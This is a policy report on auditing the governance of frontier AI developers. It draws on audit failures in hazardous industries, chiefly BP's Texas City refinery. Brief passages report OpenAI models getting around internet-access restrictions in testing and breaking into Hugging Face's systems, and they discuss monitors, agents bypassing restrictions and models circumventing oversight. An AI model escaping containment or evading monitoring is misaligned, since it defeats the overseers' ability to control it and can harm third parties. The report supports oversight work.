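# What audit evidence from hazardous industries implies for auditing the governance of frontier AI developers

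## What is a governance audit of an AI developer, and who carries one out today?

A governance audit of a frontier AI developer is an independent check of how the company identifies, makes decisions about and controls catastrophic risks. Frontier AI developers are the few firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, defines catastrophic risk, in typical terms, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder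 without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

Oil refineries, airlines, nuclear plants and banks have undergone outside checks of this kind for decades. Their record, which includes favorable audits shortly before disasters, is the main evidence on what such checks can achieve, because AI developers have no history of catastrophes and very few audits. The terms for these checks are also unsettled. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) uses "third-party assessment" for a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models or systems. A law that requires one of these practices may not require the others.

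### What the auditor examines

A governance audit examines the company that develops an AI model. A model evaluation tests what the model can do or tends to do, by giving it tasks such as finding exploitable flaws in software and scoring the results. An audit of a finished application, such as a program that a hospital uses to sort patients, checks how well that product works in one setting and for whom. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can help a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. A governance auditor would check who inside the company received that result and how soon, what the company had promised to do about such a result, whether it kept the promise, and whether anyone with doubts had the power to delay the release.

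Good model evaluations cannot replace a governance audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. It argues that risk emerges from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices interact, and that harm can arise even if the company never releases the model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface before release. Through that interface, they cannot see the internal monitoring and containment that failed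 in this case.

A governance auditor's material falls under six headings:

- The safety framework, which is the developer's written policy on which risks it will accept, what safeguards it requires and who decides. The auditor compares the document with what staff do.
- Release decisions. The auditor reconstructs what the decision makers knew about a model's dangerous capabilities, which safeguards they relied on and whether they applied the thresholds in the framework.
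- Internal deployment, meaning the developer's use of its own models in research and operations, often before release. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to find out whether automated monitors cover the consequential activity of AI agents, whether staff review what the monitors flag, and whether agents can bypass the restrictions on them.
- Security, above all the protection of model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. A thief who copies the weights has the model.
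- Incident handling. In Illinois a developer will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An auditor can check whether staff would recognize such an incident in time.
- The powers of boards and safety staff, including who can stop a project and to whom an unhappy safety researcher can take a concern.

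To do this, the auditor needs access to more than the model. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power, which can show how much of its resources a company actually devotes to safety work. Their scope is also wider than the Illinois definition of catastrophe, covering misuse, unintended model behavior, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI.

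### Audits, inspections and their relatives

People use the word "audit" loosely for at least five arrangements. They differ in who acts, with what powers and how often.

| Type of check | Who acts | Powers | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An outside firm or nonprofit, usually under contract to the company | Access to records, staff and systems under a contract or statute; a report, but no power to order changes | At intervals, often yearly |
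| Inspection | Officials of a regulator | A legal right to enter and examine; often a power to order repairs, impose fines or halt operations | On a schedule, after an event or without notice |
| Continuous supervision | A regulator's staff with a standing assignment to one company or site | The powers of an inspector, plus a steady flow of internal information | All year round |
| Certification | A regulator, an accredited body or company employees acting on a regulator's behalf | Granting, refusing or withdrawing an approval | Before first use, then at renewal or after major changes |
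| Embedded assessment | Independent evaluators with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents | Whatever the developer has agreed to, which may include publishing findings and taking them to the board | From a few days to continuous |

These arrangements differ more in their powers than in how often they take place. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it, and any action is then up to the board, the public or a prosecutor. An inspector with legal powers may be able to stop the work the same day. A certifier can refuse a certificate, but how much that constrains the company depends on whether it can operate without one.

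Embedded assessment is the newest type for AI, and it borrows from the supervision of other industries. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power, banking and meat production as industries where on-site evaluation is already common, and US law provides for it in all three. At AI developers, it has so far happened only with the company's consent. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026 and, with Redwood Research, a second at OpenAI that summer. Both were narrow in scope, and neither audited the whole company's governance.

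A handful of specialist organizations now do nearly all of this work, and most of them test models. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessors still rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers do give assessors more access, they typically use individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

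### How much an auditor can conclude

Two auditors can reach the same favorable verdict on very different evidence. One might review documents that the company chose, while the other examines its live systems and interviews staff for a month. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The level describes the audit rather than the company's performance, so a developer could do badly in an AAL-2 audit.

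At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice in AI at this level and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and can draw conclusions about risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

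The upper two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, require auditors to assume even less and to cover the full range of relevant systems, organizational processes and risks. AAL-3 is a step toward this, but only at AAL-4 can the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider both levels technically and organizationally infeasible for now and call for research and early pilots to make them feasible.

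AAL-1 is too low for a governance audit because it lets an auditor draw conclusions mainly about a system, and few about the people who run it. At either level available today, an auditor cannot rule out that a determined company has hidden something important, so a reader of a clean AAL-2 report would still be trusting the developer to some extent.

The scale is a proposal, and some of its many authors work at organizations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the field's growth. No law yet refers to it. Illinois, for instance, tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for this kind of work as nascent. The first auditors there will have to decide for themselves how much of what the company tells them to accept without checking.

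### Compliance and adequacy

Nearly every American rule on the subject starts from the developer's own safety framework. An outsider can check both the developer's compliance with that framework and the framework's adequacy. For example, a company might promise that specialists will spend 40 hours trying to break a model's safeguards before each release. An auditor checking compliance would find out whether they spent the 40 hours, while one checking adequacy would judge whether 40 hours is enough, whether the specialists were any good, and whether the company should release such a model at all.

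Compliance is easier to audit because the standard is written down, the evidence is in company records, and two competent auditors should usually agree. But the company being audited writes the standard, so a developer with vague or lenient commitments can pass every year. Promising a great deal risks a public finding against the developer, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise promising less.

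Auditors who judge whether a framework is adequate avoid that problem but face a harder one. The Center for Democracy and Technology observes that evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that experts agree little on which risks are central or how they might arise. An auditor who calls a framework inadequate is therefore often setting one expert judgment against another. Legislators face a similar difficulty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed.

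### The law in December 2026

No rule in the table below yet requires a developer to undergo a governance audit. The California and European rules are in force but contain no such requirement. Illinois has enacted one that starts in 2028, and the other two entries are bills.

| Rule | Status | What outsiders do | Start | Compliance or adequacy of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No required audit; the state receives summaries from the company | January 1, 2026 | Neither |
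| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | In force for companies that signed it | Test models | August 2, 2025; enforcement of the underlying law from August 2, 2026 | Neither; the subject is the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Audit the company every year | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Compliance, plus an assessment of internal controls |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | In a conference committee; lapses after January 5, 2027 | Audit the company every year and evaluate its models and risk report every four months | January 1, 2027, in the Senate amendment | Compliance, plus the adequacy of the company's risk report |
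| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, 2026; not enacted | Audit compliance every year; at the largest developers, assess adequacy continuously | One year after enactment for audits; later for adequacy | Both |

California came first with *SB 53*, which requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a framework, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer normally sends these every three months, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, which also lists a duty to comply with the framework. The law doesn't require anyone independent to confirm that the company complies. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but the sponsors dropped them to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The summaries give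 officials information about internal deployment that the public lacks, but that information comes from the company itself.

Developers can choose to follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote the code's Appendix 3.5, in which signatories undertake to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Model evaluations do not examine the company's decisions, so a developer could satisfy this provision even if its safety staff had no power to delay anything.

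Illinois requires an independent audit, which the earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York do not, as the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law starts in stages, so summaries give different dates for it. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, when developers must begin to file disclosure statements, but they don't have to have a framework or hire an auditor until a year later. A company that first qualifies after that has 90 days to comply. The first audit reports may therefore not appear until well into 2028.

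The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks. That section lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. The section does not set the thresholds. A developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) therefore describes the audit as a check that companies comply with their own standards.

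One clause goes further by requiring the auditor to assess internal controls in detail, including how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor could use it to report that a safety chief has no authority, even if the company's framework never promised the role any. It is unclear how far auditors will take this. The act gives them access to "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not mention interviews or live systems, and the developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Penalties for skipping the audit or breaking the framework reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state attorney general can sue. Publicity may matter more than the fine to a company with revenue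 in the billions.

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered on July 23, would combine an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, with a second, more frequent check. The developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days, and independent evaluators would examine its models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would judge the rigor of the company's risk methods and the completeness of its report, and would state whether they disagree with any of its claims, including the overall level of risk. They would also assess how far the models can automate AI research. They would therefore be judging the company's account of its risks and safeguards, which is close to judging the framework but not quite the same.

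The Massachusetts proposal may not become law. The Senate passed the AI provisions on July 24 as part of a $575.4 million economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House version has no such provisions. A conference committee has had both versions since July 30 and was still negotiating in early December, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). If the chambers do not agree by January 5, 2027, the bill fails. The industry is divided over the four-month cycle. Anthropic supports the proposal, while OpenAI has asked lawmakers to consider an annual audit on the Illinois model and warned against "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

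The main proposal in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), draws the clearest line between the two kinds of check. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with cosponsors from both parties. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader package, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire an auditor each year to check compliance with their own frameworks. Its wording closely follows the Illinois act, but it also gives the auditor access to personnel and systems. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer pass by promising very little.

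Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal license. It would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, for internal use of models as well as for releases. It would report to the government and the company simultaneously, at least every six months. In the terms of the earlier table, this is closer to supervision than to an audit, except that private assessors do the work. They would judge adequacy by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed method for that calculation. Under the bill, each verifier would propose its own, subject to the Under Secretary's approval.

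The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable license to engage a verifier. If the same text became law early in 2027 and officials used all the time allowed, developers would not be required to engage a verifier until mid-2028 or later.

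## Do audits in hazardous industries predict or prevent accidents?

People who defend audits often claim both that a good audit result predicts safety and that auditing improves it. The first claim means that plants that pass have fewer accidents than plants that fail. The second means that a plant has fewer accidents than it would have had without the audit. Either claim can be true without the other. If auditors identify the worst plants and managers then repair them, auditing prevents accidents, but a poor result no longer predicts them. If auditors grade plants accurately but nobody acts on the grades, the results predict accidents, but the audits don't prevent any.

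The evidence below does not establish that audits predict or prevent major accidents. Accident investigations and studies of audits show in detail how audits go wrong, but not how often. A large randomized comparison shows that government inspections reduce ordinary workplace injuries, which are a different outcome from major accidents.

### What auditors had found at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, contrary to the startup procedure. Shortly after 1 p.m., the control system showed about 8 feet of liquid in the tower, but the actual level was 158 feet. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack from the 1950s that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited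 the vapor. The explosion and fires killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the vent, and injured 180 others.

The fullest account of the explosion is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency. At the CSB's urging, BP also set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel examined how BP managed safety at all five of its American refineries, but did not look for the cause of the explosion.

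In the four years before the Texas City explosion, auditors and other reviewers reported many of the weaknesses that the CSB later identified as contributing to it.

| Date | Type of check | Main findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Process safety audit | 9 percent of recommendations from hazard analyses still open, some since 1993; changes to units without the required risk review | In 2004, auditors again found overdue actions and changes made before approval |
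| 2002 | Study ordered by the site's director | "Serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident"; more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years | A spending program mainly for tanks, docks and utilities, not for processing units |
| 2003 | Audit under BP's general safety policy | Equipment in poor condition, deficient training, tolerance of overdue safety actions | A campaign to make workers follow site rules |
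| March 2004 | Process safety audit | No design calculations for many pressure relief valves, a gap known for about ten years | Managers never completed the relief study for the unit that exploded |
| January 2005 | Safety culture survey of 1,080 employees | "An exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | Managers accepted the findings; the explosion came two months later |

Many of these findings led to little repair work. The refinery's closure rate for process safety actions fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, against a target of 90 percent. The site's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since 2003, when BP stopped counting it toward bonuses. By the end of 2004, staff had closed only 33 percent of the actions arising from investigations of process safety incidents. BP's refining leadership nevertheless asked the site to cut its 2005 budget by another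 25 percent, and the refinery's manager negotiated back less than half of that.

The auditors also missed a good deal. Neither process safety audit contained a finding about the unit that exploded. The teams came from other BP sites and had one week, so they sampled instead of checking every requirement in every unit. Federal rules call for an audit every three years to verify that procedures and practices are adequate and that staff follow them. According to the CSB, BP's auditors concentrated on management systems and did not verify what was done in practice. The Baker Panel reached a similar view of BP's American refineries generally. It criticized the auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audits and BP's reliance on its own employees. It also found that the auditors mostly checked whether the legally required systems were in place and paid little attention to whether those systems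 were making the refineries safer.

Before the explosion, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, had made only one planned process safety inspection of the site, in 1998. Its other inspections followed accidents, complaints or referrals, and over 20 years it collected $77,860 in penalties. After the explosion, its inspectors identified 301 violations of the most serious kind, and BP paid $21 million. Texas City is therefore evidence about internal audits at a site the regulator rarely inspected on its own initiative. It is weaker evidence about independent auditors of the kind that Illinois will require AI developers to hire from 2028.

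Some audit findings are too common to show a company which site is about to explode, even if the adverse audits look like predictions in hindsight. When BP's internal auditors reviewed 35 of the company's safety audits from 2003, for example, they found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 business units. Operating data singled out Texas City much more clearly. In August 2004 the process safety manager showed colleagues that the refinery accounted for more than 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process safety incidents so far that year, and for 45 percent over five years.

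### Why low injury rates misled BP

BP's executives received reassurance as well as warnings. In July 2004, managers told the visiting head of refining and marketing that the Texas City refinery's recordable injury rate was its "best ever". The rate counts recordable injuries per 100 full-time employees per year and excludes deaths, so the deaths of three workers there in 2004 did not raise it.

Most recordable injuries come from falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that usually hurt one person. A major accident at a refinery is more likely to start with corrosion, excess pressure, a leak or a broken instrument, and these can persist for years without injuring anyone. At Texas City, injury statistics improved while escapes of material from pipes and vessels rose 52 percent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

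CSB showed that the injury rate affected decisions as well as morale. A BP vice president for safety said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not, because injury rates had improved. A 2004 report to BP's chief executive described "real advancements" in safety across refining and marketing and omitted the refinery's three major accidents that year. On March 15, 2005, the site's own safety plan warned that the refinery would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On March 17, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

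BP had been warned that it needed separate indicators for major hazards. British regulators told it so after three serious incidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, and three BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the same advice in 2004. The Baker Panel noted that other companies also used injury rates to judge process safety. The practice continued after Texas City. In 2010, executives were aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to praise its injury record on the day it exploded.

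An AI developer's nearest equivalent would be a rate of everyday failures, such as harmful answers per million conversations. The company can measure that rate weekly and take pride in lowering it, but an auditor could learn little from it about whether a thief could copy the model's weights or whether an AI agent working inside the company could get around its restrictions.

### Documents and the work itself

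The Texas City auditors were weakest at detecting differences between the written safety system and the work people did. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half of them it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not review the computer records that showed it. An auditor who asked for the startup procedure would have received an old version that staff had marked as up to date.

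Other records were no more reliable. Workers ticked off critical startup steps they had not completed. Someone had ticked off the safety analysis for the trailers, although nobody had seriously assessed the hazard. Maintenance staff could close a repair order in the computer system before doing the repair, so a count of completed repairs might have misled an auditor.

One piece of reasoning on file was circular. A safety review had concluded that the tower could not credibly overfill because it had a level gauge and an alarm. But the refinery did not then classify those instruments as critical to safety, so they were not prioritized for maintenance, and investigators found no record of any work on the gauge in the previous five years. Each document might have passed an audit on its own. To see the problem, an auditor would have had to read the review, identify what its conclusion depended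 on and inspect the gauge.

Auditors stay with the documents for ordinary reasons. A team with a week on site can read the procedures for every unit but will probably not see one start up. Documents are also easier to sample than work, which happens at all hours and which people may do more carefully when someone is watching.

Texas City is one case, but investigators of other accidents have made similar complaints. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analyzed 44 reports on major accidents. They collected the passages in which investigators described what could have happened but did not, and used them to work out how investigators think an audit should function and where real audits fell short. They sorted the shortcomings into nine types and four broader groups:

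- Auditors misjudged how much a threat mattered.
- They did too little about known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- Auditors paid too little attention to critical hazards. Some concentrated on paperwork, and some "failed silently", missing a threat while praising the company's performance.

Texas City belongs mainly in the second group and partly in the fourth. Because the sample includes only accidents, it can show how audits fail but not how often. The investigators also made their judgments afterwards, when they knew which hazard had mattered.

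In a companion paper, *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson and the same colleagues studied the corrective actions that follow audits. They asked whether audits examine hazardous daily work or mostly deal with paperwork, and concluded in their subtitle that audits provide "comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems". Hutchinson, who works in safety, came to the subject as a critic, and told the podcast The Safety of Work about becoming "so disillusioned" with the amount of safety work the job required.

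BP's response to its 2003 audit is a good example of a company reassuring itself without fixing the problem. The auditors' first recommendation was that leaders stop tolerating overdue safety actions and unaddressed major risks. The refinery responded with a program that dealt largely with workers' behavior and personal safety. It could then record a response to the finding even though the equipment stayed in poor condition.

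A governance audit of an AI developer could go the same way, and Brundage and colleagues list preventing a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges for the field. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that staff will review whatever its automated monitors flag. An auditor can confirm that the policy exists, that someone is responsible for it and that staff have been trained, without learning whether anyone opened last month's flagged items, how long that took, or what happened to the worrying ones. The developer's logs may well show this, as BP's did, which is a reason to require auditors to compare the logs with the policy rather than just permit them to.

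The Baker Panel told its technical consultants to find out whether BP's safety systems worked in practice or were merely "paper systems". The consultants compared procedures with actual performance on a sample of topics, and the panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people. They interviewed hourly workers without a BP lawyer or union representative present, and promised not to share what they heard with the company. The review took most of a year and followed a disaster, which may explain the cooperation the panel received. An annual auditor would have less time and less cooperation.

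### The accidents that did not happen

Defenders of auditing can reasonably object that most of this evidence comes from disasters. When an auditor notices a corroded pipe and the company replaces it before it fails, there is no accident for a federal agency to report on. Accident reports will therefore include almost no successful audits, however many there have been.

Even a useful audit can look useless from such a collection of accident reports. Suppose, hypothetically, that auditors pass 9,000 plants and fail 1,000. Over the next year, one in every 1,000 passing plants has a major accident, compared with five in every 1,000 failing plants. Nine of the 14 accidents happen at plants that passed, even though a failing plant was five times as likely to have one. To test whether audits predict accidents, researchers would need the later records of all 10,000 plants, but accident reports cover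 only the 14 that had accidents.

Investigators also look harder after an explosion, and any large plant has overdue repairs for them to find, so OSHA's 301 violations are difficult to interpret. OSHA did not comprehensively inspect any of the refinery's 29 other processing units, so nobody could compare them with the unit that exploded.

The Baker Panel came closer to a comparison because it visited all five refineries. It found instances of poor operating discipline, tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about serious risks at each one. Only one refinery had exploded, and the other four had no comparable disaster in those years. These weaknesses may well make an accident more likely, but they did not distinguish the refinery that exploded from the other four.

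One of the four, in Toledo, Ohio, had a fatal naphtha release and fire in 2022, which CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects with Texas City. The fire came 15 years after the panel's report, too long afterwards to be strong evidence that the report predicted it. The connection still casts some doubt on completed paperwork as a measure of safety. CSB had closed 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations by 2025, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

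The defenders' reply has limits too. If successful audits are invisible, nobody can assume there are many of them. Investigations are also good evidence of how a particular audit failed, because investigators can trace who received a finding and what that person did about it. The vice president's explanation for not intervening at Texas City would be important evidence even if every other refinery audit had worked.

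### An experiment with inspections

California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspection targets in hazardous industries at random, which allowed researchers to test whether inspections prevent injuries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The study found no evidence that the inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of survival.

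This is much stronger evidence of prevention than any investigation can provide. Workplaces were selected for inspection at random, so the result cannot be explained by safer companies volunteering or by regulators picking the worst ones. It does not show whether inspection results predict accidents, because the study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, not workplaces that did well in an inspection with those that did badly. The inspectors were also government officials who could impose penalties, so an auditor who can only write a report might achieve less. Field experiments on audits themselves have addressed other questions. In Gujarat, India, for example, researchers changed how factories' pollution auditors were chosen and paid.

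A fall in injuries also doesn't establish a fall in major accidents, which are too rare for a study of this size to detect a change in their rate. Suppose one plant in 1,000 has a major accident each year. A group of 409 plants would have about two in five years. If inspections halved the risk, the inspected group would have about one, and a difference of one accident could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need roughly 47,000 plant-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving at the usual 5 percent significance level, which would take about 115 years with 409 plants per group.

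Researchers who avoided the wait by treating injuries as a stand-in for major accidents would repeat BP's mistake, because the two have different causes. An inspector who makes a company put a guard on a saw or a rail on a platform prevents injuries, but neither would have fixed the gauge on the Texas City tower. Focusing on injuries can also divert attention from catastrophes. CSB criticized OSHA for concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. Under that policy, a refinery with a low injury rate but a growing number of leaks had little reason to expect an inspection.

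The statistical problem is worse for AI developers because there are few of them and they have had no catastrophes to count. A regulator could still run an experiment on safeguard failures. It could choose at random which of a developer's safeguards the auditors examine in a given quarter, then have a separate team test all of them six months later and compare the failure rates. If the examined safeguards failed less often, the regulator would know that auditing gets faults repaired. It would still have to argue for each safeguard that those faults could contribute to a catastrophe.

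## How does an AI developer differ from a refinery, an airline or a bank?

A lesson about audits in another industry applies to AI developers if the conditions that made it true there also exist at AI developers. At BP's Texas City refinery, managers left problems found in audits unrepaired while their superiors pressed for budget cuts. An AI developer hurrying to release a model could leave problems unfixed for similar reasons, so that lesson probably transfers. Methods that depend on long accident records don't transfer, because AI developers have no such records. Evidence about how people respond to warnings generally transfers better than methods of calculating risk.

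Eight differences matter most for audit design. The top five in the table weaken a familiar audit method, and the other three strengthen one.

| Difference at an AI developer | Effect on audit methods |
|---|---|
| No record of catastrophes | Weakens any attempt to grade auditors or developers by later accidents |
| Hazards not fully listed | Weakens checklists |
| No agreed measure of safety | Weakens pass-or-fail verdicts on the level of risk |
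| Monthly changes to systems | Weakens annual audits and long-lasting certificates |
| Scarce outside expertise | Weakens second opinions and the rotation of auditors |
| Few companies | Strengthens full coverage, since a regulator can examine every developer instead of a sample |
| Extensive digital logs | Strengthens comparisons of written policy with what staff and AI agents did |
| Repeatable tests | Strengthens the reconstruction of incidents and the checking of repairs |

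### Missing lists, yardsticks and experts

A refinery auditor can work from a list of known dangers, such as overfilled towers and corroded pipes, because refineries have had accidents of each kind. AI developers are still discovering the dangers in their work. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, did not consider the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic later discovered that contractors had held conversations there without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It then raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low and said that other unknown problems of this kind now seemed more likely. An auditor who checked only the hazards in the February report would have missed this one. Checklists are still useful for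 known dangers, but an auditor of an AI developer also needs time to look for unlisted hazards.

Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital ratio with a legal minimum. The ratio is imperfect, but it gives both sides a common number to argue about. AI developers have no equivalent for catastrophic risk, and an assessor with good access can still disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very low catastrophic risk by automating research and development, and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company's August report that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A regulator could read that as a pass or a fail,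 so even an audit of compliance with a written threshold may come down to judgment.

That review appeared on November 5 and covered models from July 15. A delay of almost four months would hardly have mattered at Texas City, where the vent stack dated from the 1950s. But an AI developer may have replaced a model by the time an auditor reports on it.

METR, which took part in both embedded assessments, has also agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents described below. Doing so much of the work gives it experience, but a regulator who doubts its conclusions has few other assessors to consult. Expertise was short even within a single investigation. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators in the OpenAI investigation had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

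### How little a clean record proves

Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe, which makes 20 company-years. If each had the same annual probability *p* of a catastrophe, the chance of this record would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 14 percent. The rule of three, a common statistical shortcut, approximates this *p* by dividing three by the number of company-years, which gives 15 percent.

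At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the clean record therefore cannot rule out a risk of about one catastrophe per company every seven years. This is an upper bound, so the true risk may be far lower. To lower the bound to 1 percent a year, the five companies would need 300 clean company-years, or 60 years each. The calculation also assumes constant risk. If more capable models are more dangerous, clean years with weaker models provide little evidence about the risk from stronger ones.

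Assessors do give weight to clean records. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of enabling a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is sensible evidence against common failures, which heavy use would probably have exposed, but weak evidence about rare ones. By the same rule, ten weeks without a major incident would exclude only rates above about 0.3 a week, or 16 a year.

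It is harder still to show that auditing reduces the risk. Suppose unaudited developers have a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe and audits cut it to 0.5 percent. A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the 5 percent significance level, would need this many company-years in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With ten developers, five in each group, the study would last about 940 years. Researchers would expect about 70 catastrophes in that time, 47 of them at the unaudited companies. Even a study of the 95 reactors that Nuclear Engineering International counts under American oversight would take about a century. Airlines, by contrast, make tens of millions of flights a year, which is enough to measure a very low accident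 rate. Other industries with rare disasters need to count a more frequent event instead.

### How nuclear regulators count precursors

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts precursors, which are events or faults that could have led to a major accident if other safeguards had also failed. The major accident here is core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains how an event qualifies. Plant operators must report certain events, and NRC staff screen the reports for those that may have brought a reactor closer to core damage. Analysts then calculate how close the reactor came.

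The calculation depends on the kind of event. If a backup generator was broken for three months, analysts estimate how much that raised the probability of core damage during that time. If the plant lost its outside power supply, they estimate the probability that core damage would have followed, given the power loss and any equipment that was already broken. A case of broken equipment counts as a precursor if the increase in probability is at least one in a million. For a sudden event such as a power loss, the threshold is higher at some plants. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

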